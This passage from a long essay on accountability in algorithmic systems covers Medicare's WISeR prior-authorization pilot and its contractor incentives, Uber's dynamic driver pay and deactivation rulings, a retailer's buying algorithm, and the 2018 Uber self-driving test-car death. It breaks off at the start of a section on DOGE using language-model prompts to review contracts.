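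CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* explains how the contractors earn their money. When a contractor refuses a request, CMS starts from the average amount Medicare spends on that service in the region. When a contractor denies a claim for treatment already given, CMS starts from the amount Medicare would have paid. It then applies a discount, a payment rate and a quality adjustment. If the discount is a percentage taken off the savings, the payment is

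$$\text{payment} = \text{savings} \times (1 - \text{discount}) \times \text{rate} \times \text{quality}.$$

With invented figures of $5,000 in savings, a 10% discount, a 20% rate and a quality adjustment of 1, a contractor earns $900 for refusing a request and nothing for approving it. The quality adjustment can reduce what a contractor earns from refusals, but it adds nothing for a contractor that approves every request correctly and on time, because it applies only to refusals.

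CMS has added several safeguards. A licensed clinician must review every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like at the contractor's expense. The contractor gets at most one payment per patient for each service, and loses it if a resubmission or an appeal succeeds. CMS also audits decisions, and can cut an inaccurate contractor's pay or remove the contractor from the pilot.

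How well these work depends on how often someone challenges or catches a wrongful refusal. Suppose 20% of wrongful refusals are overturned, and each of these costs the contractor an extra $100 to process. The average wrongful refusal then still earns $700:

$$0.8 \times 900 - 0.2 \times 100 = 700.$$

Audits could be a stronger deterrent, because the quality adjustment affects all of a contractor's payments. A contractor earning $10 million would lose $500,000 from a 5% cut, as much as it would gain from about 700 wrongful refusals. But auditors have to find enough wrongful refusals to justify the cut.

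### Complaints and early results

Problems appeared quickly. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* describes letters CMS sent between January and March, confronting four of the six contractors about backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of denials. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained the letters by suing CMS. According to Cohen's *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (2026), about 1,000 pages the group released earlier contained reports of patient harm as well as widespread delays and denials.

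Doctors and patients called the pilot "horrendous" in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026). In June, Democrats in Congress asked CMS for more data (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). Yaver (2026) objects in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* that the pilot delays care for the patients who need it most. Backlogs are weak evidence that pay distorts decisions, since an overwhelmed contractor on a flat fee would have them too. The denial patterns that CMS questioned are more relevant.

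The pilot seems to have reduced use of the services it targets. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, summarizes a study by Neprash and Barnett of the first six months. Compared with other states, spinal steroid injections fell by about 15% and the other targeted services by about 20%, while services outside the pilot did not change significantly. The counts include patients who are not on Medicare, so the fall among Medicare patients may have been larger. The counts also don't show how many of the procedures that weren't performed would have helped someone.

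Some of the fall may have come from doctors who stopped submitting requests. If those doctors were ordering useless procedures, this is what CMS wants, but the contractor earns nothing without a request to refuse. If doctors requested only appropriate care and contractors judged it correctly, the pilot would have achieved its purpose and the contractors' payments for refusals would fall to zero. Holmström and Milgrom's model suggests paying contractors a flat fee instead, with penalties for both wrong approvals and wrong refusals. That would give them less reason to look hard for waste, but it would also stop rewarding them for refusing appropriate care.

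### The five questions

1. **What was the declared purpose?** naviHealth said that it promoted appropriate care in the right setting at the right time. CMS said that WISeR would reduce waste and unsupported care while preserving access to appropriate services.
2. **Which item would have changed the decisions?** At naviHealth, the likeliest item is the length-of-stay target, together with the practice of timing reviews to the prediction. In WISeR it is probably the payment formula, though no one has yet compared contractors paid in different ways.
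3. **Who saw the problem?** Case managers, patients, nursing homes and Senate investigators saw it at naviHealth. Doctors, patients and members of Congress complained about WISeR, and CMS itself questioned some contractors' denials within weeks.
4. **Who had authority to change that item?** Managers at naviHealth and its parent company could change the target. Case managers could only recommend more days for one patient at a time. CMS controls the WISeR formula, and had already amended the payment method in December 2025, before the pilot began.
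5. **What did change it?** Appeals won some patients more days. Since 2024, CMS has barred Medicare Advantage insurers from ending care on the basis of a prediction alone, but the Senate staff still wanted rules to limit the influence of predictions on reviewers. The records that the Minnesota court ordered may reveal what happened to the 1% target after 2023. In WISeR, CMS demanded corrective action from contractors, but its guide of May 2026 still based their payments on refusals.

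## Ride-hailing platforms and an online retailer: management by algorithm

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, price, monitor, rate or discipline work. At naviHealth, supervisors set a length-of-stay target and tracked which case managers met it. Uber leaves much of a supervisor's job to software, which offers each driver one trip at a time at a price. AlgoCo, researchers' pseudonym for an online clothing retailer, used an algorithm to advise staff, who still decided what to buy. Comparing Uber and AlgoCo helps show when such software carries out managers' aims and when it changes them.

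### How an app manages drivers

Uber's software assigns rides using a method called batched matching. It collects passengers' requests for a few moments and pairs them with nearby drivers as a group, which can shorten the total wait. Each driver sees an offer and accepts or declines it. Passengers rate drivers afterwards, and a driver with a low average can lose access to the app. Uber has also tried to influence how long drivers work. The New York Times reported in 2017 that when drivers were about to log off, Uber sent them messages about how close they were to an earnings target.

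*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) describes how Uber drivers' pay has changed in Britain. Uber used to charge passengers by time and distance and keep a fixed share of the fare, at first 20% and later 25%. It introduced dynamic pricing in London in early 2023 and across the country by that summer. Uber now calculates the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using the place, the time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors that it does not disclose. Drivers cannot see the fare, and Uber forbids them to ask the passenger about it.

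Uber drivers can't change the app's settings, whatever their legal status. In 2021 an Amsterdam court held that they were employees, partly because Uber could "turn the knobs of the app" without negotiating, in the words of Social Europe's *Another win for workers*. An appeal court rejected employee status for drivers as a group in January 2026, according to Eurofound's *Uber ruling* (2026).

Drivers have to guess how the software makes decisions. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues interviewed Uber and Lyft drivers for a 2015 study and found that they used online forums to work out together how it assigned trips. Rosenblat and Stark argued a year later that Uber used such gaps in information to control its drivers. One driver told Binns and colleagues about turning down two trips, waiting for another offer and wondering, "Is the system trying to ignore me?" The driver then felt obliged to accept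 the next trip. Such a suspicion can change what drivers do even if it is wrong.

For *The Invisible Cage* (2021), Hatim Rahman spent more than three years interviewing people on a freelance platform and observing it as a registered user. The platform had introduced a rating with undisclosed criteria because freelancers' earlier scores were too alike to tell them apart. Some freelancers experimented to find out what raised their scores, while others cut back their activity on the platform. Keeping the criteria secret makes a rating harder to game, but it also leads people to act on guesses about what it rewards. A freelancer might avoid new clients to protect a score, for example, which the rating's designers may never have wanted.

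### Pay policies that no manager wrote

*FairFare* (Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports that Uber acknowledges on its website that it may test features and prices in ways it has not described. Such tests could produce a pay policy that no manager wrote. Suppose a platform charges passengers £12 for a certain trip, tries four pay offers on random groups of drivers, and keeps the one that earns it the most per request.

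| Pay offered | Drivers who accept | Profit per request | Profit if each refusal costs £8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £8 | 95% | £3.80 | £3.40 |
| £7 | 90% | £4.50 | £3.70 |
| £6 | 80% | £4.80 | £3.20 |
| £5 | 60% | £4.20 | £1.00 |

The managers chose only to measure profit per request. The £6 offer scores highest on that measure, so drivers get half the fare. If the managers also counted £8 in lost goodwill for every refusal, the £7 offer would score highest, and drivers would get £7 instead.

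Now suppose the platform runs the test separately for drivers who have rarely declined a trip, and 90% of them accept £5. The profit per request is £6.30, so the platform keeps the £5 offer for them. Many of these drivers may accept low offers because they have no other income. If so, the platform pays people less when they need the work more, even though its software holds no information about need. Managers who see this pattern in the results can stop it, and if they choose to keep it, it becomes their policy.

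Uber's chief executive told investors in February 2024 that the company was focusing on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based on drivers' preferences and patterns of behaviour. This could mean paying less to drivers who need the money, as in the example, but it could also mean sending airport trips to drivers who like them.

### What drivers' own records show

Outsiders can't rerun Uber's tests, but European and British data-protection law lets drivers ask for a copy of their own data. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, made such requests for 258 British drivers. Binns and colleagues used the records, which cover more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024, to compare pay before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing. They also held a session with 15 drivers to decide what to measure.

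The size of the fall in drivers' pay after Uber introduced dynamic pricing depends on whether waiting time is counted. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that a driver who is logged in and available is working, but Uber pays only for driving to the passenger and for the trip. Counting only that paid time, average hourly pay fell by 3%, from £37.01 in the year before dynamic pricing to £35.91 in the year after, adjusted for inflation and before drivers' costs. With waiting time included, hourly pay fell by 14%, from £22.20 to £19.06. These averages imply that the paid share of drivers' time dropped from about 60% to 53%, so most of the 14% fall came from longer waits.

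An increase in the number of drivers may have caused the extra waiting. Several people at the session blamed a recruitment drive, and one said that "it doesn't cost Uber anything" to have all those drivers on the road. The study cannot separate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay from the effects of changes in the number of drivers, passenger demand or traffic. The drivers studied had also chosen to join a scheme run by a campaigning organization, and may have had more trouble with Uber than most drivers.

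The results for Uber's share of the fare depend less on these outside changes. After reports that Uber sometimes took as much as 47%, a spokesperson said that this was not so when averaged over a week, and that the company's share had been stable for years. The drivers' records support the claim about the average: Uber's mean share was still 25%. But its median share was 29%, and it kept more than half the fare on some trips while losing money on others.

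Uber's average percentage share of fares can stay the same while the amount it keeps rises. Suppose it takes 25% of a £10 fare and 25% of a £40 fare, or £12.50 altogether. If it instead takes 10% of the first and 40% of the second, its average share is still 25%, but it keeps £17. Binns and colleagues found this pattern in the records, with Uber's share tending to be higher on more expensive trips. For each hour a driver spent on trips, the amount Uber kept after paying the driver rose by 38%, from £8.47 between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024. Inflation may explain part of the rise, and Uber has other costs to pay from this money.

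Of the 114 drivers with records for the full two years around the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. Pay also became harder to predict from experience. The researchers trained a model on trips from one year, using more than 60 variables such as distance and time of day, and tested it on the next. A model trained on 2021 explained 84% of the variation in pay in 2022, but one trained on 2022 did far worse in 2023 than guessing the average. Models trained on 2023 worked well for 2024, so drivers could probably learn the new pattern in time if Uber did not change it again.

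Evidence from elsewhere is less detailed. Calacci and colleagues collected 76,625 rides from 45 American drivers and found that passengers paid $24.71 on average, of which drivers received $13.60 before tips. Uber did not keep all of the difference, because some went on fees. In a collective action against Uber, WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* cites preliminary estimates that the foundation commissioned from the consultancy Oxera. About 67% of British drivers in Oxera's data earned less per hour under automated pay, and lost £5,337 a year on average. In the Dutch data, 48% of drivers earned less per hour.

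### The Amsterdam ruling on deactivated drivers

Software can also end a driver's work. Four drivers sued Uber in the Netherlands, where it has its European headquarters, after the company accused them of fraud and permanently closed their accounts. European data-protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect a person, so the case depended on whether a human had really made the decisions about the drivers.

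*Uber judgment*, by BDK Advokati, reports Uber's defence that its software checked drivers against dozens of rules and flagged possible fraud, but two members of a risk team made the decision. Uber said its internal protocols required them to consider other facts as well as the software's output. A lower court accepted in 2021 that humans had been involved, but on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in three of the four cases. The court found that Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the outcome, and it saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. According to TaxiPoint, the reviewers worked from an office in Krakow, and Uber had not made their qualifications clear.

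The court found that the review was not much more than a "purely symbolic act", in the translation given by Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer. The fourth driver lost this part of the case because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, which made human involvement plausible.

The court was right to ask what the reviewers contributed, since a person can approve every output without affecting any of them. But an interview is limited evidence, because a reviewer may decide before the call or weigh a file carefully without calling. It would help to know how often reviewers cleared drivers whom the software had flagged. If they cleared a third of them, their judgment mattered. If they cleared almost none, either the software was very accurate or the review added little.

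Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, notes that in related rulings on the same day, the court also treated it as automated decision-making when software matches drivers to passengers, sets prices and rates drivers. Uber and another company, Ola, had argued that explaining these processes would reveal trade secrets. The court held that this could not justify withholding everything, and that drivers should learn which factors counted and roughly how much. But it limited this right to decisions made entirely by software. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, objects that people also need an explanation when an algorithm plays a crucial part and a person makes the final decision. As the law stands, a company that adds a real human review may owe the driver less information about the software.

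In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied with the ruling the drivers had won and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

The Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber a further €825 million in August 2026 for deactivating drivers across Europe between 2018 and 2022. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator, says that Uber, without human involvement, temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud and suspended or permanently removed drivers for low ratings. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber said that it would appeal and that it had never automated permanent removals. It also called the fine disproportionate, saying it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for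 low ratings in 2021.

### What the Platform Work Directive adds

The European Union adopted the Platform Work Directive in 2024, partly to close such gaps. Each member state must write the directive's requirements into its own law. The directive covers the roughly 43 million people in the EU who find work through digital platforms, whether they are employees or self-employed.

Platforms must tell workers which automated systems they use, which main factors the systems take into account and how much each one matters. Workers can ask a person to explain a decision that software made or supported, and they no longer lose this right when a human signs off on the decision. The platform must give them written reasons if it suspends their account or refuses to pay them. They can also ask for a review, and the platform must respond within two weeks. A human must make any decision to suspend or close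 an account.

The directive also requires platforms to evaluate, at least every two years and with workers' representatives taking part, how their automated systems affect workers. If they find a high risk of discrimination or a breach of workers' rights, they must act to prevent it from happening again, if necessary by changing or abandoning the system. This could correct a system's objective as well as its individual decisions. However, a pay formula that lowers earnings without discriminating or breaking the law would not trigger this duty. Platforms must consult workers' representatives before making substantial changes to their automated systems, but the representatives have no veto.

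Member states had until 2 December 2026 to pass the necessary laws. Stawiska (2026) reported the next day, in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, that 23 of the 27 had missed the deadline. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, reported that Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted laws by 1 December. Lithuania appears to have been the fourth. About half of the remaining countries were debating bills. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) noted in November, in *Employees without Employers*, that the upper house of Germany's parliament had recently been asking the government to produce a draft. The British drivers whose records Binns and colleagues studied will not benefit, because the United Kingdom has left the EU.

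### An algorithm that crossed the organization chart

AlgoCo's fashion buyers had far more say over their algorithm than Uber's drivers have over theirs. Valentine and Hinds (2021), in *"Rolling Up the Leaf Node" To New Levels of Analysis*, describe AlgoCo as a company of almost 2,000 people with about 100 data scientists, whose head reported directly to the chief executive. One of the researchers worked there for ten months as an unpaid programme manager and returned a year later for another month. *The Algorithm and the Org Chart*, a later paper from the same study, follows the algorithm as it spread through a merchandising department of about 200 people.

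AlgoCo had divided its buying decisions according to its organization chart. If the company needed 500,000 items for a quarter, managers might give 100,000 to each of five teams, such as Men's or Plus, and the Men's team would give 20,000 to each of its five buyers. Each buyer worked with a planner, who calculated how the choices would affect revenue and profit. Planning managers set targets for each buyer, including one for the keep rate, the share of customers who bought an item AlgoCo sent them. Managers had drawn the divisions mainly to keep each job manageable. When sales of Plus tops outgrew one buyer, for example, they gave woven tops to one person and knitwear to another, without discussing how this might affect what the company stocked.

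Data scientists then built a tool that treated each buyer's plan as an optimization problem. The buyer chose a metric, such as the keep rate, and added constraints, such as making 10% of the items red. Within seconds the tool recommended styles and quantities, a job that used to take weeks. When buyers questioned the value of a constraint, one data scientist would answer, "Let's put it in and see." Buyers could also remove a constraint and see how the predicted result changed.

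The division of work into separate jobs turned out to be a constraint. Suppose a denim buyer and a knitwear buyer must each choose two styles. The denim styles have predicted keep rates of 60% and 40%, and the knitwear styles 70%, 65% and 62%. Working separately, the buyers choose styles that average 58.75%. A search across both jobs would replace the weaker denim style with the third knitwear style and raise the average to 64.25%. At AlgoCo, plans for a whole team likewise scored better than the combined plans of its buyers. The tool also drew attention to clothes that were part of no buyer's job, such as androgynous styles that neither the men's nor the women's buyers would pick.

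Some of this improvement was bound to happen, because the team can choose any plan that buyers could make separately, so its best plan can never have a lower predicted score. The study reports these predictions and does not compare actual sales. A shop with a single style of jeans might also lose customers who are not included in the keep rate, which covers only people who were sent something.

The data scientists could point out such conflicts but could not settle them. In an earlier reorganization of the women's department, they had wanted to divide buying by customers' age, which predicted the keep rate better than any other customer characteristic. Merchandising executives doubted that tastes differed much by age and preferred to divide buying by price. The executives had authority over their own department, and they got their way. Later the manager of the Plus team agreed to try planning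 for the whole team at once. Its buyers would no longer have individual targets, and their roles might change from season to season.

The planners' work changed sooner. The tool took over many of their calculations, and by the end of the study buyers were making plans in meetings without the planners. The planners said they were busier than ever, partly because some had moved on to organizing the company's data. The company had begun to separate its data categories from its job titles, but a year after the main study it had not reorganized the buying department as a whole.

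### Carrying out managers' aims, or changing them

Uber's pay system mostly supports the view that software carries out managers' aims more exactly. The company presumably already wanted to earn more from each trip in 2016, but under a fixed commission it could not charge a passenger more without also paying the driver more. Dynamic pricing removed that constraint, and Uber's managers chose to introduce it. Other companies have made different choices. Binns and colleagues cite a study of the food-delivery company Wolt, whose couriers found its algorithmic management less harsh than Uber's.

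But Simon's point about constraints applies here too. The 25% commission used to guarantee drivers three-quarters of every fare. Once Uber dropped it, software could also vary the drivers' share to get a better result, so the effective objective changed even if no manager's aim did.

Some managers at AlgoCo changed their minds about what they wanted. The vice president of buying came to think that buyers had been choosing for an average client and had poorly served customers at the extremes of age, price or style. The tool made it easier to plan for particular groups of customers, although the department had been discussing this before the tool existed. The managers could see what they gave up by keeping each constraint and decide whether to keep it, whereas drivers had no say in whether the fixed commission stayed.

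The argument that a company's aims can shift without anyone deciding to change them rests mainly on experiments like the invented one, and little public evidence exists about how Uber's tests work. Managers could check for such shifts by listing, before a test, the pay policies they would be willing to defend in public. If the winning policy is not on the list, optimizing the metric has led the company to a policy its managers did not intend.

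### The five questions

1. **What was the declared purpose?** Uber promised drivers flexible work, and said that it removed drivers to prevent fraud and poor service. AlgoCo wanted to help buyers plan stock that would meet their targets.
2. **Which item would have changed the decisions?** For drivers' pay, it is probably the pricing formula and the metric that Uber uses to judge it, though no outsider has been able to vary either. For deactivations, it is the fraud rules and the rating threshold. At AlgoCo, the metric, the constraints and the division of jobs all changed the recommendations.
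3. **Who saw the problem?** Drivers noticed that their pay no longer followed the fare, and Worker Info Exchange helped them gather evidence. At AlgoCo, data scientists and buyers discovered the conflict together while using the tool.
4. **Who had authority to change that item?** Uber's managers controlled the formula and the rules, while drivers could only decline a trip or log off. AlgoCo's buyers could change the metric and the constraints for their own plans, but only their managers and executives could redraw the jobs.
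5. **What did change it?** Uber itself replaced the fixed commission in 2023. The Amsterdam ruling gave some drivers a right to an explanation without changing how Uber set their pay, which WIE International's lawsuit now seeks to do. At AlgoCo, the tool's own predictions persuaded managers to try planning by team, but they had not settled on a new structure when the study ended.

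## The 2018 Uber test-car death: safety divided among parts

While Uber used its app to manage drivers, another division was developing self-driving cars. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of its test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a crash with a self-driving car. Rafaela Vasquez, the Uber employee in the driver's seat, was supposed to take over in an emergency, but she was looking down while a television show streamed on her phone.

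The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents but does not assign legal fault. Its investigators found no mechanical defect that could have contributed to the crash. The driving system reported no failures during the trip, and its software operated as designed in the final seconds.

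### The last six seconds

The car was a modified Volvo XC90 on a route that Uber's test cars had driven about 50,000 times. It detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software then classified each object and predicted where it would go.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
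| 5.2 | 44.6 | Lidar detects her as an unknown object, which the software expects to stay still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | The classification changes to a vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | The classification changes to a bicycle |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | She is an unknown object again, now partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer around her |
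| 1.2 | 43.2 | She is a bicycle fully in the car's path, there is no longer room to steer around her, and a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |

The software tracked Herzberg for about four seconds before it predicted that she would be in the car's way. Every time her classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions. Speed can't be calculated from a single position, so the software treated her as stationary. When a classification lasted a little longer, it predicted that she would travel along her lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

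Avoiding her 1.2 seconds before impact would have required harder braking than Uber allowed. In such an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not warn the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision, not if it could only soften the impact.

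The delay sounds like the decisive mistake, but Uber's braking limits probably mattered more by then. Uber capped automatic braking at 7 m/s² and allowed it to build up by only 5 m/s² each second, so reaching full force from nothing took 1.4 seconds. Without the delay, braking within those limits could have reduced the car's speed in the remaining 1.2 seconds by roughly

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 5 \times 1.2^2 = 3.6 \text{ m/s},$$

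or 8 mph. The car would still have hit Herzberg at more than 30 mph. If it had braked at the full 7 m/s² at once, the impact speed would have been about 18 mph.

### What each choice was for

The braking limits kept the car's movements smooth, and the delay was meant to prevent false stops. Uber worried that the software would detect hazards that did not exist and manoeuvre violently to avoid them. This was partly a safety concern, because a car that brakes hard for no visible reason may get hit from behind. Other vehicles had run into the back of Uber's test cars in 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents, though the NTSB does not say how many of these followed sudden braking.

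The Volvo came with an emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians. Uber had it switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, and Volvo made this possible. Both companies thought the two systems were incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. In a simulation by Volvo, the factory system avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 versions of her walk and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham, a British research centre, tested the same model on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a great deal before hitting it.

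Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. But the operator now had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and no colleague was there to notice if the operator was using a phone.

The division had no formal safety plan, no safety department and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing. That job also fell to the head of operations, who had no background in safety management. The NTSB identifies no purpose for this arrangement, but it meant that nobody had to consider the other decisions together.

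Suppose four safeguards (Uber's software, Volvo's emergency braking and two operators) each miss one hazard in ten, independently of the others. All four together would miss one hazard in 10,000. Switching off the Volvo system raises that to one in 1,000, and then removing an operator as well raises it to one in 100. An engineer or manager who makes one of these changes may reasonably think the remaining safeguards are enough, without knowing that a colleague is relying on the same safeguards to justify removing another.

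The real safeguards were not independent, either. People who supervise a machine that rarely fails tend to stop watching it, which researchers call automation complacency. If the software became ten times as good, missing only one hazard in 100, but its operator came to miss half of those, the pair would miss one in 200 and be only twice as good as before.

Uber wanted to avoid collisions. It told operators to prevent them, and the software was designed to avoid them within its limits. But no person or department was responsible for making sure that the car, the operator and the monitoring together avoided them. Uber's instructors used motorized dummies to train operators for jaywalkers, while its engineers were testing software that was not designed to account for jaywalking.

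### Leveson's four conditions for control

Nancy Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* treats safety as a problem of control. In her account, accidents happen when the people and machines that should keep a system within safe limits fail to do so, which can happen even if every part works as designed. Accident investigators, by contrast, often look for a chain of failures that starts with a broken part or a careless person. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* develops the model and also questions the belief that operators cause most accidents.

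Control requires four things: a goal, a means of acting, a model of the process and feedback about its current state. A thermostat has a set temperature, a switch for the heating, a built-in assumption that heating warms the room, and a thermometer. If someone moves the thermometer to a different room, the thermostat will fail even though all its parts still work. In Tempe, everyone who might have prevented the crash lacked at least one of the four requirements.

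| | Goal | Means of acting | Model of the process | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Prevent collisions | Brakes and steering | Training on the system's limits, then 73 trips on the route | A clear view of the road, which she was not watching, and an alert 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Engineers | Smooth driving and few false stops, as well as avoiding obstacles | The software | No intention to jaywalk, and an operator who would be paying attention | Recordings and notes from test drives |
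| Managers | More test cars on the road | Staffing, rules and monitoring | One person with a tablet could do two jobs | Videos of operators, which they rarely watched |
| State officials | Allow testing under ordinary traffic law | Power to suspend testing | No application describing how Uber tested | No reports required before the crash |

The managers' lack of feedback is the hardest to excuse. Each car had a camera pointed at the operator. Between April 2017 and February 2018, supervisors checked only a few of the videos but caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine, but did not begin regular checks. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos before the crash. In late 2017, she had received a performance award based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

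Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, thought that Uber's managers had become complacent too. In a statement attached to the report, he wrote that they had dropped the second person partly because the tests were going so well.

Leveson's conditions are broad enough that an investigator could probably find one missing after almost any accident, so they can't show which gap mattered most. Simulations and track tests are better for that. The conditions are more useful before an accident, because a manager who had filled in the table in 2017 would have noticed that Uber was relying on operators' attention and rarely measuring it.

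### The nearest human

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. It said that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and poor handling of their complacency. It also cited Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs as contributing factors.

*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal article, reports that prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, which had quickly settled with Herzberg's family. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had announced in 2020 that it would sell its self-driving division for $4 billion, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads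 guilty* (2023). Gizmodo's *Human Pleads Guilty in First Ever Self-Driving Pedestrian Death* treated the plea as the answer, "it's the human," to a long debate about blame.

Madeleine Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, has a name for this pattern. The crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it, and so protects the technology. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) applies the idea to airline pilots, who are legally responsible for a plane even while software is flying it. (Philosophers also worry about the opposite case, a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly take the full blame.)

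There is a strong case for holding Vasquez responsible. She knew that Uber prohibited phones, and Arizona law forbids drivers to watch television. She was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including one stretch of 26.5 seconds, and looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. She later told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but its records showed otherwise. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking, so Vasquez did not need to meet the standard of instant response questioned in the law-journal article.

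Vasquez therefore had more control than Elish's term suggests, and her sentence does not seem unfair. But it is not a sufficient response to the death. She could have saved Herzberg by watching the road, but she could not turn the Volvo's emergency braking back on or put a second person in the car. Punishing her changed neither, and the next operator would have had the same dull job. Her guilt also doesn't reduce Uber's responsibility, since both can be responsible for the same death.

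### What changed, and two crashes in 2024

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test a week later. When it resumed that December, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, it had changed most of the items that mattered:

- Two people rode in each car, and a camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.
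- Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. Uber had moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which system's commands took priority.
- The software kept an object's earlier positions, expected some people to jaywalk, and braked without the delay, even if only to soften an impact.
- A new safety department, independent of the development team, had a head with long experience in the field.

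In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped in time. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay, though only at low speeds. Once the two companies had a reason to fix the radar conflict that had seemed to justify switching off a safeguard, they did so within nine months.

The crash influenced the testing guidance that Pennsylvania issued in July 2018. Arizona had still not changed its requirements when the NTSB reported in November 2019, so another company could have tested there as Uber had.

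The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) found some of the same problems in cars that Ford had sold to the public. Ford's BlueCruise system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. In early 2024, two cars using it hit stationary vehicles in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people, and neither the drivers nor the cars braked. As in Tempe, the design depended on human attention that the company monitored poorly. Ford used a camera to check where drivers were looking, but a brief glance at the road reset its timer, and the system could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in front of it. Drivers could also turn off automatic emergency braking.

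The NTSB again put the driver first in its account of the Philadelphia crash, with good reason, because she was speeding and impaired by alcohol. The comparison with Tempe is also weaker because both Ford crashes were probably beyond the abilities of Ford's collision-avoidance systems, whereas Volvo's would probably have saved Herzberg or greatly slowed the car. Sometimes the nearest human is the main cause. After a Tesla killed a woman in her home in June 2026, investigators found that its driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, according to Newsday's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026).

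### The five questions

1. **What was the declared purpose?** Uber was testing its driving system to improve it, and operators were there to prevent collisions.
2. **Which item would have changed the decisions?** Software that kept Herzberg's earlier positions and expected jaywalkers would probably have prevented the crash. So would an attentive operator and, in most simulations, Volvo's emergency braking. Removing only the one-second delay would not have been enough.
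3. **Who saw the problem?** Operators regularly met jaywalkers, and supervisors had caught operators using phones. Nobody had the job of putting these facts together with the limits of the software.
4. **Who had authority to change that item?** Engineers controlled the software, and managers controlled staffing and monitoring. Vasquez could take over the car but could change none of these. Arizona could suspend testing, though it had not asked Uber for the information it would have needed to judge the risk.
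5. **What did change it?** Herzberg's death led Uber to commission reviews and then change the software, the staffing and the management of safety. The criminal case ended more than four years after those changes and dealt only with Vasquez.

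## US contract and grant reviews of 2025: instructions typed to a language model

A prompt is the text that tells a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, what to do. In early 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had created that January to cut spending, used prompts to help choose which veterans' contracts and humanities grants the US government should cancel. Unlike Australia's aged-care formula, which the country's health department had spent years on, these prompts were short instructions in ordinary English that left the model to interpret important words.

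### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

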